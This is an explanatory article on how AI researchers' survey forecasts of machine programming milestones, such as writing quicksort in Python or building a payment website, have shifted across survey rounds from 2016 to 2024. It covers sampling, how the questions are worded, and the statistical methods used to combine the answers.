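# How Expert Forecasts of When Machines Will Write Software Change Over Time

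## Who has been asked when machines will write software

Since 2016, several survey teams have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to write software. In one of their questions, respondents estimate when a system will be able to write short, readable Python code that sorts a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the prospects and effects of advanced AI, first asked this question in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. In December 2024 it ran another round with a questionnaire that its methods *FAQ* describes as almost unchanged. A second team surveyed the same research community about similar milestones in 2019 and reached some of the people who had answered in 2016.

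The sorting question is a case of *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of a program from a specification, examples or a description in ordinary language. The wider term *machine programming* covers any writing of software by machines, from a short function like this one to a whole project. A *milestone* is a task or occupation described in a survey, for which respondents estimate a date. The organisers combine the answers for each milestone into a single forecast, and the *median date* is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached under that forecast.

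A *revision* is the change in the median date, in calendar years, from one survey round to the next. For example, the median date for machines that outdo people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a revision of thirteen years. We use calendar years because most people think in terms of years from now, and respondents who answer "in ten years" in every round are moving their date one year later each year.

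A revised forecast sometimes reflects news about AI, but the date can also change because the organisers reworded the question, reached different people, or calculated the date differently. How much of a revision different respondents could explain depends on who received each survey, and the samples changed more than the headline comparisons suggest.

### The five survey rounds

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), knew of 19 surveys that had asked for a date for human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They added a long list of narrow tasks, many of which nobody had forecast before, as far as they knew. Zhang and Dafoe then worked on the 2019 survey, which shares questions with the 2016 one.

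All five rounds recruited by writing to researchers who had recently published papers at leading venues. Through 2022, these were the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

| Round | Answers collected | Who received the survey | Responses | Response rate |
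|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat above the 15% of 2023 |
| 2019, new respondents | 16 September to 13 October 2019; corrected form, 10 to 14 March 2020 | 2,652 authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 524, of which 296 analysed | 20% |
| 2019, repeat respondents | Late 2019 | The 352 respondents of 2016 | 84, of which 49 matched to their 2016 answers | 24% |
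| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022; 20,066 addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023; 19,874 addresses | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% |

The details for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the 2024 round only in September 2026, and the table uses the figures that Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported that month. Because of this delay, even the newest answers in the series are now nearly two years old.

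The response rates are less comparable than they look because each survey made different exclusions. In 2019 the organisers received 524 responses, but 214 of those people had skipped the forecasting questions, and another 14 gave probabilities that fell over time or text that couldn't be read as a number. The remaining responses came from 11% of the people contacted. The 15% rate for 2023 excludes 1,607 dead addresses; including them would lower it to about 14%. For 2024, Portfolio reports that the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, which reduced the sample from 2,052 to 1,580. None of these rates is unusual for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but said that mailings to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate near 10%.

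Most rounds used a *cross-sectional sample*, meaning respondents newly drawn for that round. Recruitment expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and the organisers tested whether this affected the results. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very close to those of the other participants. The expansion therefore probably explains little of that year's large revision.

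That test does not cover the longer comparison with 2016, over which the pool of conference authors can change. The 17% response rate implies that the 2022 survey went to roughly 4,300 people, who were only half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. The 2019 team contacted 2,652 people as the full pool of authors at the same conferences. Finding more addresses may explain part of the difference, but a field growing at anything like this pace gains many newcomers, and many of the 2022 respondents cannot have been eligible in 2016.

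A *panel sample* avoids this problem because the same people answer twice, so each person's answers can be compared. Only the 2019 survey has one. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The panel's median date for machines that outdo people at every task moved fourteen years later, while the date from the fresh sample hardly moved. With 49 people the shift is not statistically significant, and the two groups were given different definitions, so it is weak evidence that individuals changed their minds. People with a first degree from Asia, who tend to expect advanced AI sooner, also made up 14% of those who replied a second time, compared with 29% of those who did not. Still, the 49 matched answers are the only direct evidence in the five rounds about how individual researchers revise their forecasts.

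### How many people answered the programming questions

Far fewer people considered any one programming task than took the surveys. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2016 each researcher saw four of 32 tasks, so about 44 of the 352 respondents saw each task, and fewer answered if some left blanks. The same allocation in 2022 would give at most about 92 per task. By 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks, and Grace and colleagues report around 250 estimates for each. If the 2024 round kept that list, its 1,580 respondents would give about 160 per task.

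Half of the respondents state how probable a milestone is by certain years, and the other half state the years by which its probability reaches certain levels. For the sorting program in 2016, this further split leaves perhaps 22 people in each half.

Some critics have taken the small numbers as a sign that respondents skipped questions, but AI Impacts replies that people answered 96% of the questions they saw, on average. It also says, correctly, that the smaller group is still an unbiased sample of all respondents because questions were assigned at random. Small samples are still imprecise, however, so a shift of a year or two in the sorting milestone between 2016 and 2022 could easily be noise.

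More people answered questions about whole occupations. In 2023, 774 people received questions on when machines could fully take over certain jobs, including "AI researcher", which involves a good deal of programming. That year's survey also added seven new tasks, among them building a website that handles payments and finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software. These are much closer to commercial programming than sorting a list is, but there are no answers about them from before 2023, so the longest run of answers is for sorting a list, the most trivial of the programs.

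### What "expert" means in these surveys

In all five rounds, an expert is someone who authored or co-authored a paper at one of the chosen venues, usually in the previous year. This is a reasonable test of whether someone knows machine learning, but it doesn't test for experience with program synthesis or professional software engineering. An author who works on image recognition is as likely to receive the sorting question as one who builds coding systems.

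The surveys also don't select people for skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skills, and that specialists in many fields have done poorly when researchers checked their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an overview from April 2026, argues that the biggest weakness of such surveys is that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI, which makes it hard to know how far to trust anyone's probabilities.

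Respondents also answer quickly. The organisers of the 2023 survey estimated that it took a median of 16 minutes, and they paid respondents $50. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match people at everything. This can count in the survey's favour, because it makes it unlikely that people with a cause dominate the sample. But it also means that a typical date for a programming milestone is a guess that a well-informed person made in about a minute.

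The organisers still consider such guesses worth collecting because researchers know the technology and have watched it progress, and because the average of many noisy estimates can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor. AI Impacts argues that governments and companies will act on some guess about the future anyway, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. It asks readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

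A more specific worry for forecasts of machine programming is that some groups of researchers are under-represented. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. The 2019 survey also leaned towards academics and less cited authors. By 2024, according to Portfolio, the organisers thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably also under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

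The absence of people who work at the best-resourced laboratories matters because the surveys count a task as feasible once one of those laboratories could implement it in less than a year. These insiders are best placed to judge that, because they can try a coding system months before its release. It is harder to say whether their absence makes the forecast dates too late. They know more, but they may also be more optimistic about their own products, and the surveys contain no separate programming forecast from them that would settle the question.

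Respondents are also judging the future of their own trade. In 2023, the question they skipped most often was how many years it would be before machines could take over the job of AI researcher, although 90% of those who saw it answered. The survey also asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) sorted these replies into standard job families, and the most common was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 mentions. Programmers and mathematicians may be among the last, or people may see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of anyone else's.

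### Other sources of forecasts

Surveys of authors have run the longest, but there are now several other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts it questions repeatedly. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, users post probabilities and can change them at any time, so revisions appear continuously instead of once per survey. Samotsvety, a small group of practised forecasters, has published its own dates for general AI. Other forecasters build models that calculate a date from stated assumptions about, for example, computing power or the pace of past progress. The AI Futures Project uses this approach to forecast when there will be what it calls an automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding work of a leading AI company.

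## What counts as a machine writing software

A forecast date means little unless it is clear what has to happen by then. The survey milestones range from one that doesn't require a machine to write any code to doing the work of a whole profession. The table lists ten of them, roughly from easiest to hardest. The surveys don't rank their milestones by difficulty, so the order is a judgement, and some could be swapped. For example, beating the best human team at hacking is arguably harder than fine-tuning a language model.

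| Milestone | What the machine gets | What it has to do | Rounds, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting long lists | Shorter lists to train on, but not the form of the solution | Learn to sort efficiently lists of numbers much longer than any in its training | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| Python for simple algorithms | A specification of a sorted list, and a few examples of quicksort at work | Write concise, efficient, readable Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort | 2016, 2019, 2022, 2023 |
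| Finding a vulnerability | The code of widely used software | Find a serious vulnerability, primarily through a machine-learning system reading the code | 2019 |
| Winning a hacking competition | A place in the final of DEF CON's Capture the Flag contest | Beat the best human team, fully autonomously, while that team makes no substantial use of AI | 2019 |
| Patching a flaw | A one-sentence description of the task | Find a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, and fix it | 2023 |
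| Building a payment website | A set of specifications | Build from scratch a site that can handle payments: frontend, backend and secure payment integration | 2023 |
| Fine-tuning a language model | A one-sentence description of the task | Download an open-source model and train it further, so that it improves on a benchmark measure fixed beforehand | 2023 |
| Replicating a paper | A study published at a leading machine-learning conference | Replicate it to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2023 |
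| Doing and writing up a study | A research question in machine learning, in one sentence | Conduct a study that informs the answer, and write a paper that a leading conference could accept | 2023 |
| The job of AI researcher | No description beyond the job title | Do the job better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | 2016, 2022, 2023 |

The two security milestones from 2019 are in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and the other descriptions are in the appendix to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts made only minor edits to the older descriptions between 2016 and 2022.

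Sorting long lists only requires the machine to learn a procedure, as small neural networks of the time were starting to do. A background note in the question mentions two such systems. The original Neural Turing Machine couldn't do this kind of sorting. Neural Programmer-Interpreters could, but only by training on step-by-step records of a running program, which contained much of the solution. Respondents in 2023 were still reading this note, which cites papers from 2015. The Python milestone is the first that requires a program, and it explicitly requires the system to write code that sorts a list rather than just sort one.

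Zhang and colleagues wanted the milestones they added to have clear criteria for whether they had been met. They mostly succeeded, but the hacking milestone could become impossible to judge. It requires a human team that doesn't rely much on AI tools, which was easy to find in 2019. If every strong team comes to rely on such tools, no final will include a suitable opponent, and nobody will be able to say whether a machine has met the milestone.

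All five 2023 tasks in the table rule out further human input, a condition missing from the Python question. Their standards are otherwise uneven. The flaw to be patched doesn't have to be serious, but the 2019 vulnerability does. The fine-tuning task requires only some improvement on a single measure, so the program may be quite short. The payment website's description includes no test of whether the site is secure enough to use.

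None of the AI Impacts rounds up to 2023 included a question about when machines could take over a software developer's job. The four named occupations were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI researchers also have to decide what is worth studying, so a late date for their job doesn't imply an equally late date for programmers. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is a closer match because it covers only coding.

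### Feasible, achieved, adopted, or better and cheaper

Two people who agree about how AI will develop can still give different dates for the same milestone if they have different events in mind. In the AI Impacts surveys, a narrow task counts as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Zhang and colleagues asked when a milestone would be *achieved and made public*. For whole occupations, AI Impacts asks when unaided machines could do the work *better and more cheaply* than people. Most people outside the field care about *adoption*, when businesses actually use the machines, but none of these questions covers it, and the occupation question includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

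Suppose that in January 2030 a leading laboratory has everything it needs to build a system that creates payment websites, and could finish it in ten months. The milestone is feasible in 2030. The laboratory has other priorities, so it doesn't demonstrate a finished site until 2032, when the milestone is achieved and made public. At first, each site costs more in computing and checking than a human developer would charge. The machine becomes both better and cheaper than a developer in 2034. Most shops wait until 2037 to switch because they have existing contracts and staff, and worry about who pays if money goes missing. All four dates are correct, even though they span seven years.

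The order of these dates can vary. A shop may accept a worse website at a tenth of the price, in which case adoption comes before machines are better than people. But feasibility should come before achievement, at least if one of the best-resourced laboratories is the first to do the task, because the definition of feasibility allows up to a year for the work. That definition sets no limit on cost, so a payment website that took a million dollars of computing would count as feasible.

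Zhang and colleagues changed the standard because outsiders can check whether somebody has published a result, but not what a laboratory could do within a year. They adjusted some descriptions to match. For example, a song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40, in AI Impacts' wording, became a song that reaches it. The wording of the Python description barely changed, but under the new standard respondents in 2019 were estimating a later event than respondents in 2016.

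Zhang and colleagues point out that if the 2019 date is earlier than the 2016 date, despite the harder standard, then beliefs must have changed. If it is later, respondents may just be allowing for the time between a task becoming feasible and somebody doing it. The reasoning is sound, but "certain" is too strong a word for the first case, because the 2019 survey averaged only 36.5 forecasts per milestone, mostly from different people than in 2016.

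Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether a task is infeasible or just neglected. One milestone was to beat the best human players at Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. No machine had done it by 2022. Zhang and colleagues thought it might already be feasible, because most winners of the game's annual AI contest came from academic groups with relatively little computing power, and no large laboratory seemed to have tried. The contest's organisers suspected that the problem was still too hard for current methods.

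Surveys also differ in how they compare machines with people. In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. New respondents in 2019 received an easier definition: machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and cost didn't matter. An easier target should be reached sooner, but the forecast was about the same as in 2016. It seems likely that many respondents answered about human-level AI in general and paid little attention to the definition's details. A less likely explanation is that researchers had become more pessimistic by just enough to offset the easier definition.

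### Hard cases for the Python question

The details matter more to anyone who has to judge whether a machine has met a milestone. The Python question, for example, is harder to apply than it looks.

In the question, the system is "given only" the specification and the examples, but a language model may have seen quicksort thousands of times in its training data. If "given only" refers to the input for the task, such a model passes by writing good code, even if it is largely reproducing code from its training. If the phrase also covers training, the model fails however good its code is, because it has already seen quicksort.

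Other AI Impacts milestones provide evidence for both readings. Some explicitly limit training, such as the one that requires a machine to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. The Python question has no such limit, which favours the reading on which training doesn't matter. But the question about sorting long lists requires a system to learn "without being given the form of the solution", and there "given" clearly covers training. In 2016 many respondents probably pictured a small network trained for this one purpose. By 2023 respondents were more likely to think of a general language model and the text that a user types into it. The same wording may therefore have described an easier task in the later round, and forecasts could have changed for that reason even if respondents' expectations of the technology had not.

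A tester could partly avoid the problem because the milestone covers "simple algorithms like quicksort", not just quicksort. The tester could invent a simple procedure that isn't in any textbook, show the system a few examples of it running, and ask for the code, which the system couldn't produce from memory alone.

Suppose a system receives some sorted lists but not the name of the algorithm. On a strict reading, withholding the name is correct, since it isn't one of the two things the system gets. Most people would test this by typing "write quicksort in Python" into a chatbot, which gives the system more help than the question allows. But the question does allow more than finished lists, because the examples should show lists *undergoing* quicksort, which presumably means the intermediate steps. Nobody could identify the algorithm from the finished lists, because every correct method puts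 the same numbers in the same order. A system that writes efficient sorting code from finished lists alone has therefore passed a harder test than the one described, and failing that harder test doesn't show that the milestone is unmet.

It is less clear whether the code has to be quicksort. The word "like" and the explanation that the code should sort a list both suggest that another efficient method would do. Calling Python's built-in sorting function would be concise, efficient and readable, but it's hard to describe that as implementing an algorithm.

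Finally, the Python question doesn't specify how often a system must succeed, although other milestones do. For example, a machine must beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 in at least half of its games, and it must prove publishable theorems "routinely". The Python wording could mean that a system must succeed once, 90% of the time, or almost always. The last reading is the hardest to defend, because the question doesn't require perfection and human programmers don't achieve it either.

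For sorting, it makes little difference whether the milestone requires reliable work or a single success. It is easy to test whether a program sorts correctly, and if a machine succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is one in a thousand. The same success rate is a much bigger problem for building a payment website, because every test can miss a security hole that a thief later finds. Someone who reads that milestone as requiring reliable work might reasonably give a date several years later than someone who would accept one good site.

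### Why a job gets a much later date than its tasks

Imperfect success rates are also one reason to expect machines to take over a job long after they can do many of its tasks. If a project has twenty steps and a machine gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the project without an error only about 12% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

A machine can do a whole job only when it can do the hardest part. If a job had ten unrelated tasks, each with an even chance of being feasible by 2035, the chance that all ten would be feasible by then would be about one in a thousand. Real tasks are related, since the same advance in AI often helps with several, so the true chance is higher, but still likely well below even. Many duties in a job also never appear on a list of milestones. The occupation question also requires that machines be better and cheaper,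 a condition that the narrow programming tasks don't have.

Researchers reasonably expect the job of AI researcher to be automated much later than individual pieces of research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 narrow tasks to be feasible within ten years. For the job of AI researcher, the median estimate was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The figures for the other three jobs in the same table don't match the paper's summary, which suggests a labelling error, so these numbers are best read as "many decades".

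These reasons can't explain a second, stranger gap. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). In the AI Impacts rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecast for full automation was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. It should be no later if jobs consist of tasks, because machines that can do every task can then do every job. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years and full automation an even chance within 122 years. In 2023, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116.

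Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so a gap this large almost certainly comes from the questions and how people read them, rather than from differences between the two groups. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities across the preprint and journal versions of their 2023 results.

One possible explanation is that respondents don't see jobs as simply collections of tasks. This would remove the contradiction, but it isn't obvious what would be left of a job once machines could do every task in it, because respondents to both questions are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

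The HLMI question is also the only one that tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This is probably not the main reason the forecasts differ, although respondents to the other questions may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In 2023 the forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so roughly 30% by 2037 if the probability rises in a straight line. Full automation had only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption to explain that gap, respondents would have to think it at least two-thirds likely that a disaster would seriously disrupt science within fourteen years.

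Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. This probably had some effect, since they had just considered jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. However, the 2023 forecast for a machine that can install the electrical wiring in a new house was only 17 years, so slow progress in robotics doesn't obviously explain a seventy-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs.

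Some respondents may have given a date for adoption despite the instruction not to. People think of jobs as things that employers fill, so "full automation of labour" easily brings to mind a world in which nobody works. Respondents also answered quickly, so some of them surely missed the distinction between feasibility and adoption.

The most plausible suggestion is that working through examples changes people's expectations. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could take over each of the four named jobs. They then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. After giving a late date for one difficult job, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. The people who answered about HLMI weren't prompted to think of a hard task, and the phrase "every task" doesn't suggest a particular one.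 AI Impacts could test this by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date.

Other evidence also suggests that researchers don't build up their long-range forecasts from smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether people who expected the narrow milestones early also expected human-level machine intelligence early, and found no significant correlation. The sample was modest and each person saw only three milestones, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. But if researchers reasoned from tasks to jobs to human-level machine intelligence, the correlation would probably be strong. So when researchers change their forecast for a coding task, they may not change their forecast for a whole profession.

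The jobs that respondents expected to be among the last automated fit poorly with the view that programming will be automated early. In the 2023 results of Grace and colleagues, respondents most often named jobs in the "Computer and Mathematical" family (91 answers), followed by "Life, Physical, and Social Science" (77), "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical" (56), "Management" (49), and "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media" (39).

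This is weaker evidence about programmers than it looks. The 91 answers amount to about 12% of the 774 people who received these questions, and the job family includes both mathematicians and software developers. Respondents had also just been thinking about AI researchers, which may have brought similar jobs to mind. In the same survey, the forecast was at least an even chance that machines would be able to build a payment website by 2028. Someone could consistently hold both views if they think building to a specification is the easy part of a programmer's job.

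## How answers are turned into a forecast date

Respondents in these surveys give three year-probability pairs for each milestone. The organisers fit a curve to each person's three pairs, then combine the curves into an *aggregate forecast*, a single probability distribution over dates. The median date that newspapers report is the median of this distribution, not a date that any respondent stated. Calculating it involves several judgement calls, and some of them move the date by more than most revisions do.

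### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts words each timing question in two ways and randomly assigns each person one of them for the whole survey. In the *fixed-years framing*, people state how likely a milestone is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, they state how many years it will be until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 in the fixed-years framing, which Grace and colleagues describe as a mistake in the first survey that they kept for consistency.

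Three answers give probabilities for only three years, so the organisers fit a curve that gives a probability for every year. They need the curve to combine the two framings. It also makes rounds easier to compare, because "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the 2016 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey.

Both AI Impacts and Zhang's team use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*:

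$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here *F(t)* is the probability that the milestone is feasible within *t* years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The scale stretches the curve, so doubling it doubles the number of years needed to reach any given probability. The shape, *k*, controls how the probability builds up. If *k* is 1, a milestone that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year. If *k* is larger, that chance starts low and rises.

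For each respondent, a computer searches for the shape and scale that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. It does this by least squares, which means minimising the sum of the squared gaps between each stated probability *pᵢ* and the curve's value at the matching year *tᵢ*:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2$$

If someone gives a milestone a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 20, the closest gamma curve has a shape of about 2 and gives roughly 12%, 49% and 92% for those years. The fit is good but not exact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers is only guaranteed to match two points.

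Some fits are much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers from 2023 and found that when a gamma curve can't match all three points, it tends to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Least squares treats this as an error of about ten percentage points, the same as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. But the curve reduces the chance that the milestone will take longer than 150 years from the respondent's one in ten to about one in 5,000.

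Adamczewski prefers the log loss, a measure of error that penalises misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily than least squares does. He judges informally that least squares fits more than 15% of the respondents extremely badly. Yet the aggregate forecast barely changed when he tried the log loss, other standard distributions, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though it helps that most of the original fits were acceptable.

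### Combining many curves into one

AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging them. For each year, it takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median of everyone's shape parameters and, separately, the median of everyone's scale parameters, and draw one gamma curve from those two numbers. (With an even number of people, the median is the midpoint of the middle two values.)

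A small example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose one respondent's median date is 2 years away and another's is 20 years away, and both have curves with a shape of 1, known as exponential distributions. The probability that the milestone is still unmet then halves every 2 years for the first respondent and every 20 years for the second.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
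|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent with the early forecast | 0.3 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Respondent with the late forecast | 3.0 | 20 | 66.4 |
| Mean of the two distributions | 0.6 | 5.2 | 46.4 |
| Median of the parameters | 1.7 | 11 | 36.5 |

Averaging the distributions gives 5.2 years. The early forecaster thinks there is an 83.5% chance that the milestone has happened by then, and the late forecaster thinks there is a 16.5% chance, which average to 50%. The median-parameters method gives 11 years. Both curves have a shape of 1, so the combined curve does too. Its scale is halfway between the two scales, and the median of an exponential curve is proportional to its scale, so the combined median is halfway between 2 and 20 years.

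The mean comes out earlier here because the early forecaster is already close to certain after 5 years, while the late forecaster's probability can't fall below zero to compensate. The average therefore reaches 50% once the late forecaster's probability is even modest.

With more people, the two methods often agree better about the median date and worse about the late dates. If a third respondent has a median of 2,000 years, again with a shape of 1, averaging the distributions gives a median of 19.7 years and the median-parameters method gives 20. But the 90% date is about 3,470 years away under averaging and 66 under median parameters. One person out of three who expects a very long wait is enough to keep the average probability below 90% for thousands of years, but has no effect on a median.

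Averaging has the advantage of counting everyone equally and keeping their disagreement visible. The resulting curve gives the probabilities you would hold if you believed a respondent picked at random, without knowing which one. If a third of researchers really think a milestone is thousands of years away, it is reasonable for the group's forecast to reflect that. Using the same method in every round also makes the rounds easier to compare.

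Zhang and colleagues said in the plan they registered before their analysis that they would average the distributions too. They switched to median parameters because they had found evidence, in work by Joe Tidwell and others, that these lead to more accurate forecasts. They also wanted a simpler calculation that was less sensitive to outliers. Their last reason was that averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. If five researchers each think a milestone is 80% likely, for different reasons, the group has more evidence than any one of them and perhaps should be more than 80% sure, but the average can't be higher than the highest individual forecast.

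The median-parameters method produced a steeper curve on the 2019 data, meaning that the probability rose from low to high over fewer years. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may partly come from the gamma distribution, which assumes that every milestone will happen eventually. They don't discuss another problem, which is that the method treats shape and scale separately, so the combined curve can be unlike anybody's. For example, if three people's curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 and scales of 20, 2 and 4, their median dates are about 14, 3 and 19 years away. A curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 4 has its median less than 7 years away, even though two of the three people expect to wait at least twice as long. Such an extreme result is less likely in a real survey, which has many more respondents, but it's still odd to treat shape and scale as independent facts about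 a person's beliefs when they aren't.

In the surveys, the choice between averaging and median parameters has made only a small difference to the median date for HLMI. The two methods gave nearly the same date for the 2019 answers, while for the 2016 answers averaging gives 2061 and median parameters give 2058. That three-year gap is enough to change the direction of a small revision. The 2019 date was 2060, which is a year earlier than the 2016 date if each survey keeps its own method, but two years later if both use median parameters. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 date for this reason. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning also moved the 2022 date from 2059, as AI Impacts first reported it, to 2060.

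### Why the wording of the question moves the date

People who get the fixed-probabilities framing consistently expect milestones sooner than people who get the fixed-years framing, even though both ask for the same information and are assigned at random. For HLMI in 2023, the median date was 2040 (17 years away) with fixed probabilities and 2057 (34 years away) with fixed years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023. But the framing can't account for the revision because, as Grace and colleagues point out, even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

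The gap appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting isn't responsible for it either. According to Adamczewski, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the fixed-years framing, the median answer was a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The gap also appears for more ordinary milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave machines a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing put the 50% point in that year or earlier.

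Zhang and colleagues found the effect in 2019 too. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made the forecasts for human-level machine intelligence 57% shorter, but the correct figure seems to be 43%. Their figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the number of years, with a coefficient of −0.570. Raising *e* to the power of −0.570 gives about 0.57, which means the forecasts were 57% *as long*. Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone who cites the regression to mention that none of its results would survive a Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of variables tested. The 2019 result alone could be chance, but that is hard to believe when the same effect appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

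Nobody knows why the framings give different results. A plausible guess is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. If asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, they may infer that 50 years is a relevant period, and cautious people will avoid committing to a high probability too early. When people have to supply the years themselves, they may think of small round numbers like 5, 10 and 20. There is evidence that such hints can affect estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues mention a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

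We also don't know which framing is more accurate. AI Impacts gives the two equal weight, which is sensible given that uncertainty, but if one framing is close to the truth, mixing in the other makes the forecast worse.

Equal weighting at least keeps the bias roughly constant from round to round if the questions stay the same, but they changed in 2019. For the narrow milestones, including the Python question, Zhang and colleagues replaced 10, 20 and 50 years with 1, 5 and 10 years. If respondents take hints from the listed years, this would make the 2019 dates earlier even if nobody's beliefs about AI had changed.

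### When a milestone may already be feasible

The shorter periods in the 2019 survey have a big advantage for programming milestones, because respondents may think some of these are only a year or two away, or already feasible. In the AI Impacts version, the earliest year in the fixed-years framing is ten years after the survey. A respondent who thinks machines can already write a sorting program and one who thinks it will take another eight years would both have to answer 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years.

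The fitting procedure then has to pick a curve, and the answers barely constrain which one. Suppose someone gives 95% for 10 years and 100% for the later years. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1 fits these answers to within a fraction of a percentage point, and its median is 2.3 years away. A curve with a shape parameter of 10 also fits, but its median is 6.2 years away. The choice between them depends on a tiny difference at 20 years, where the first curve gives 99.75% and the second almost exactly 100%. The respondent is very unlikely to have had an opinion about that difference.

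The fixed-probabilities framing allows an answer of zero years, which a gamma curve cannot fit exactly because every gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey. If a respondent answers zero years for all three probabilities, every curve has the same error, so there is no single best least-squares fit. The analyst has to drop the answers or replace the zeros with small positive numbers, and either choice loses the information that the respondent thinks the milestone is already feasible.

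A fitted median must therefore fall after the survey date, even if every respondent agrees that the milestone has already been reached. Averaging these curves, or taking the median of their parameters, doesn't change this. AI Impacts kept all of its 2016 tasks in 2023, regardless of whether it thought machines had achieved them. That was reasonable for comparing rounds, but it means the later lists probably include some milestones that had already been reached.

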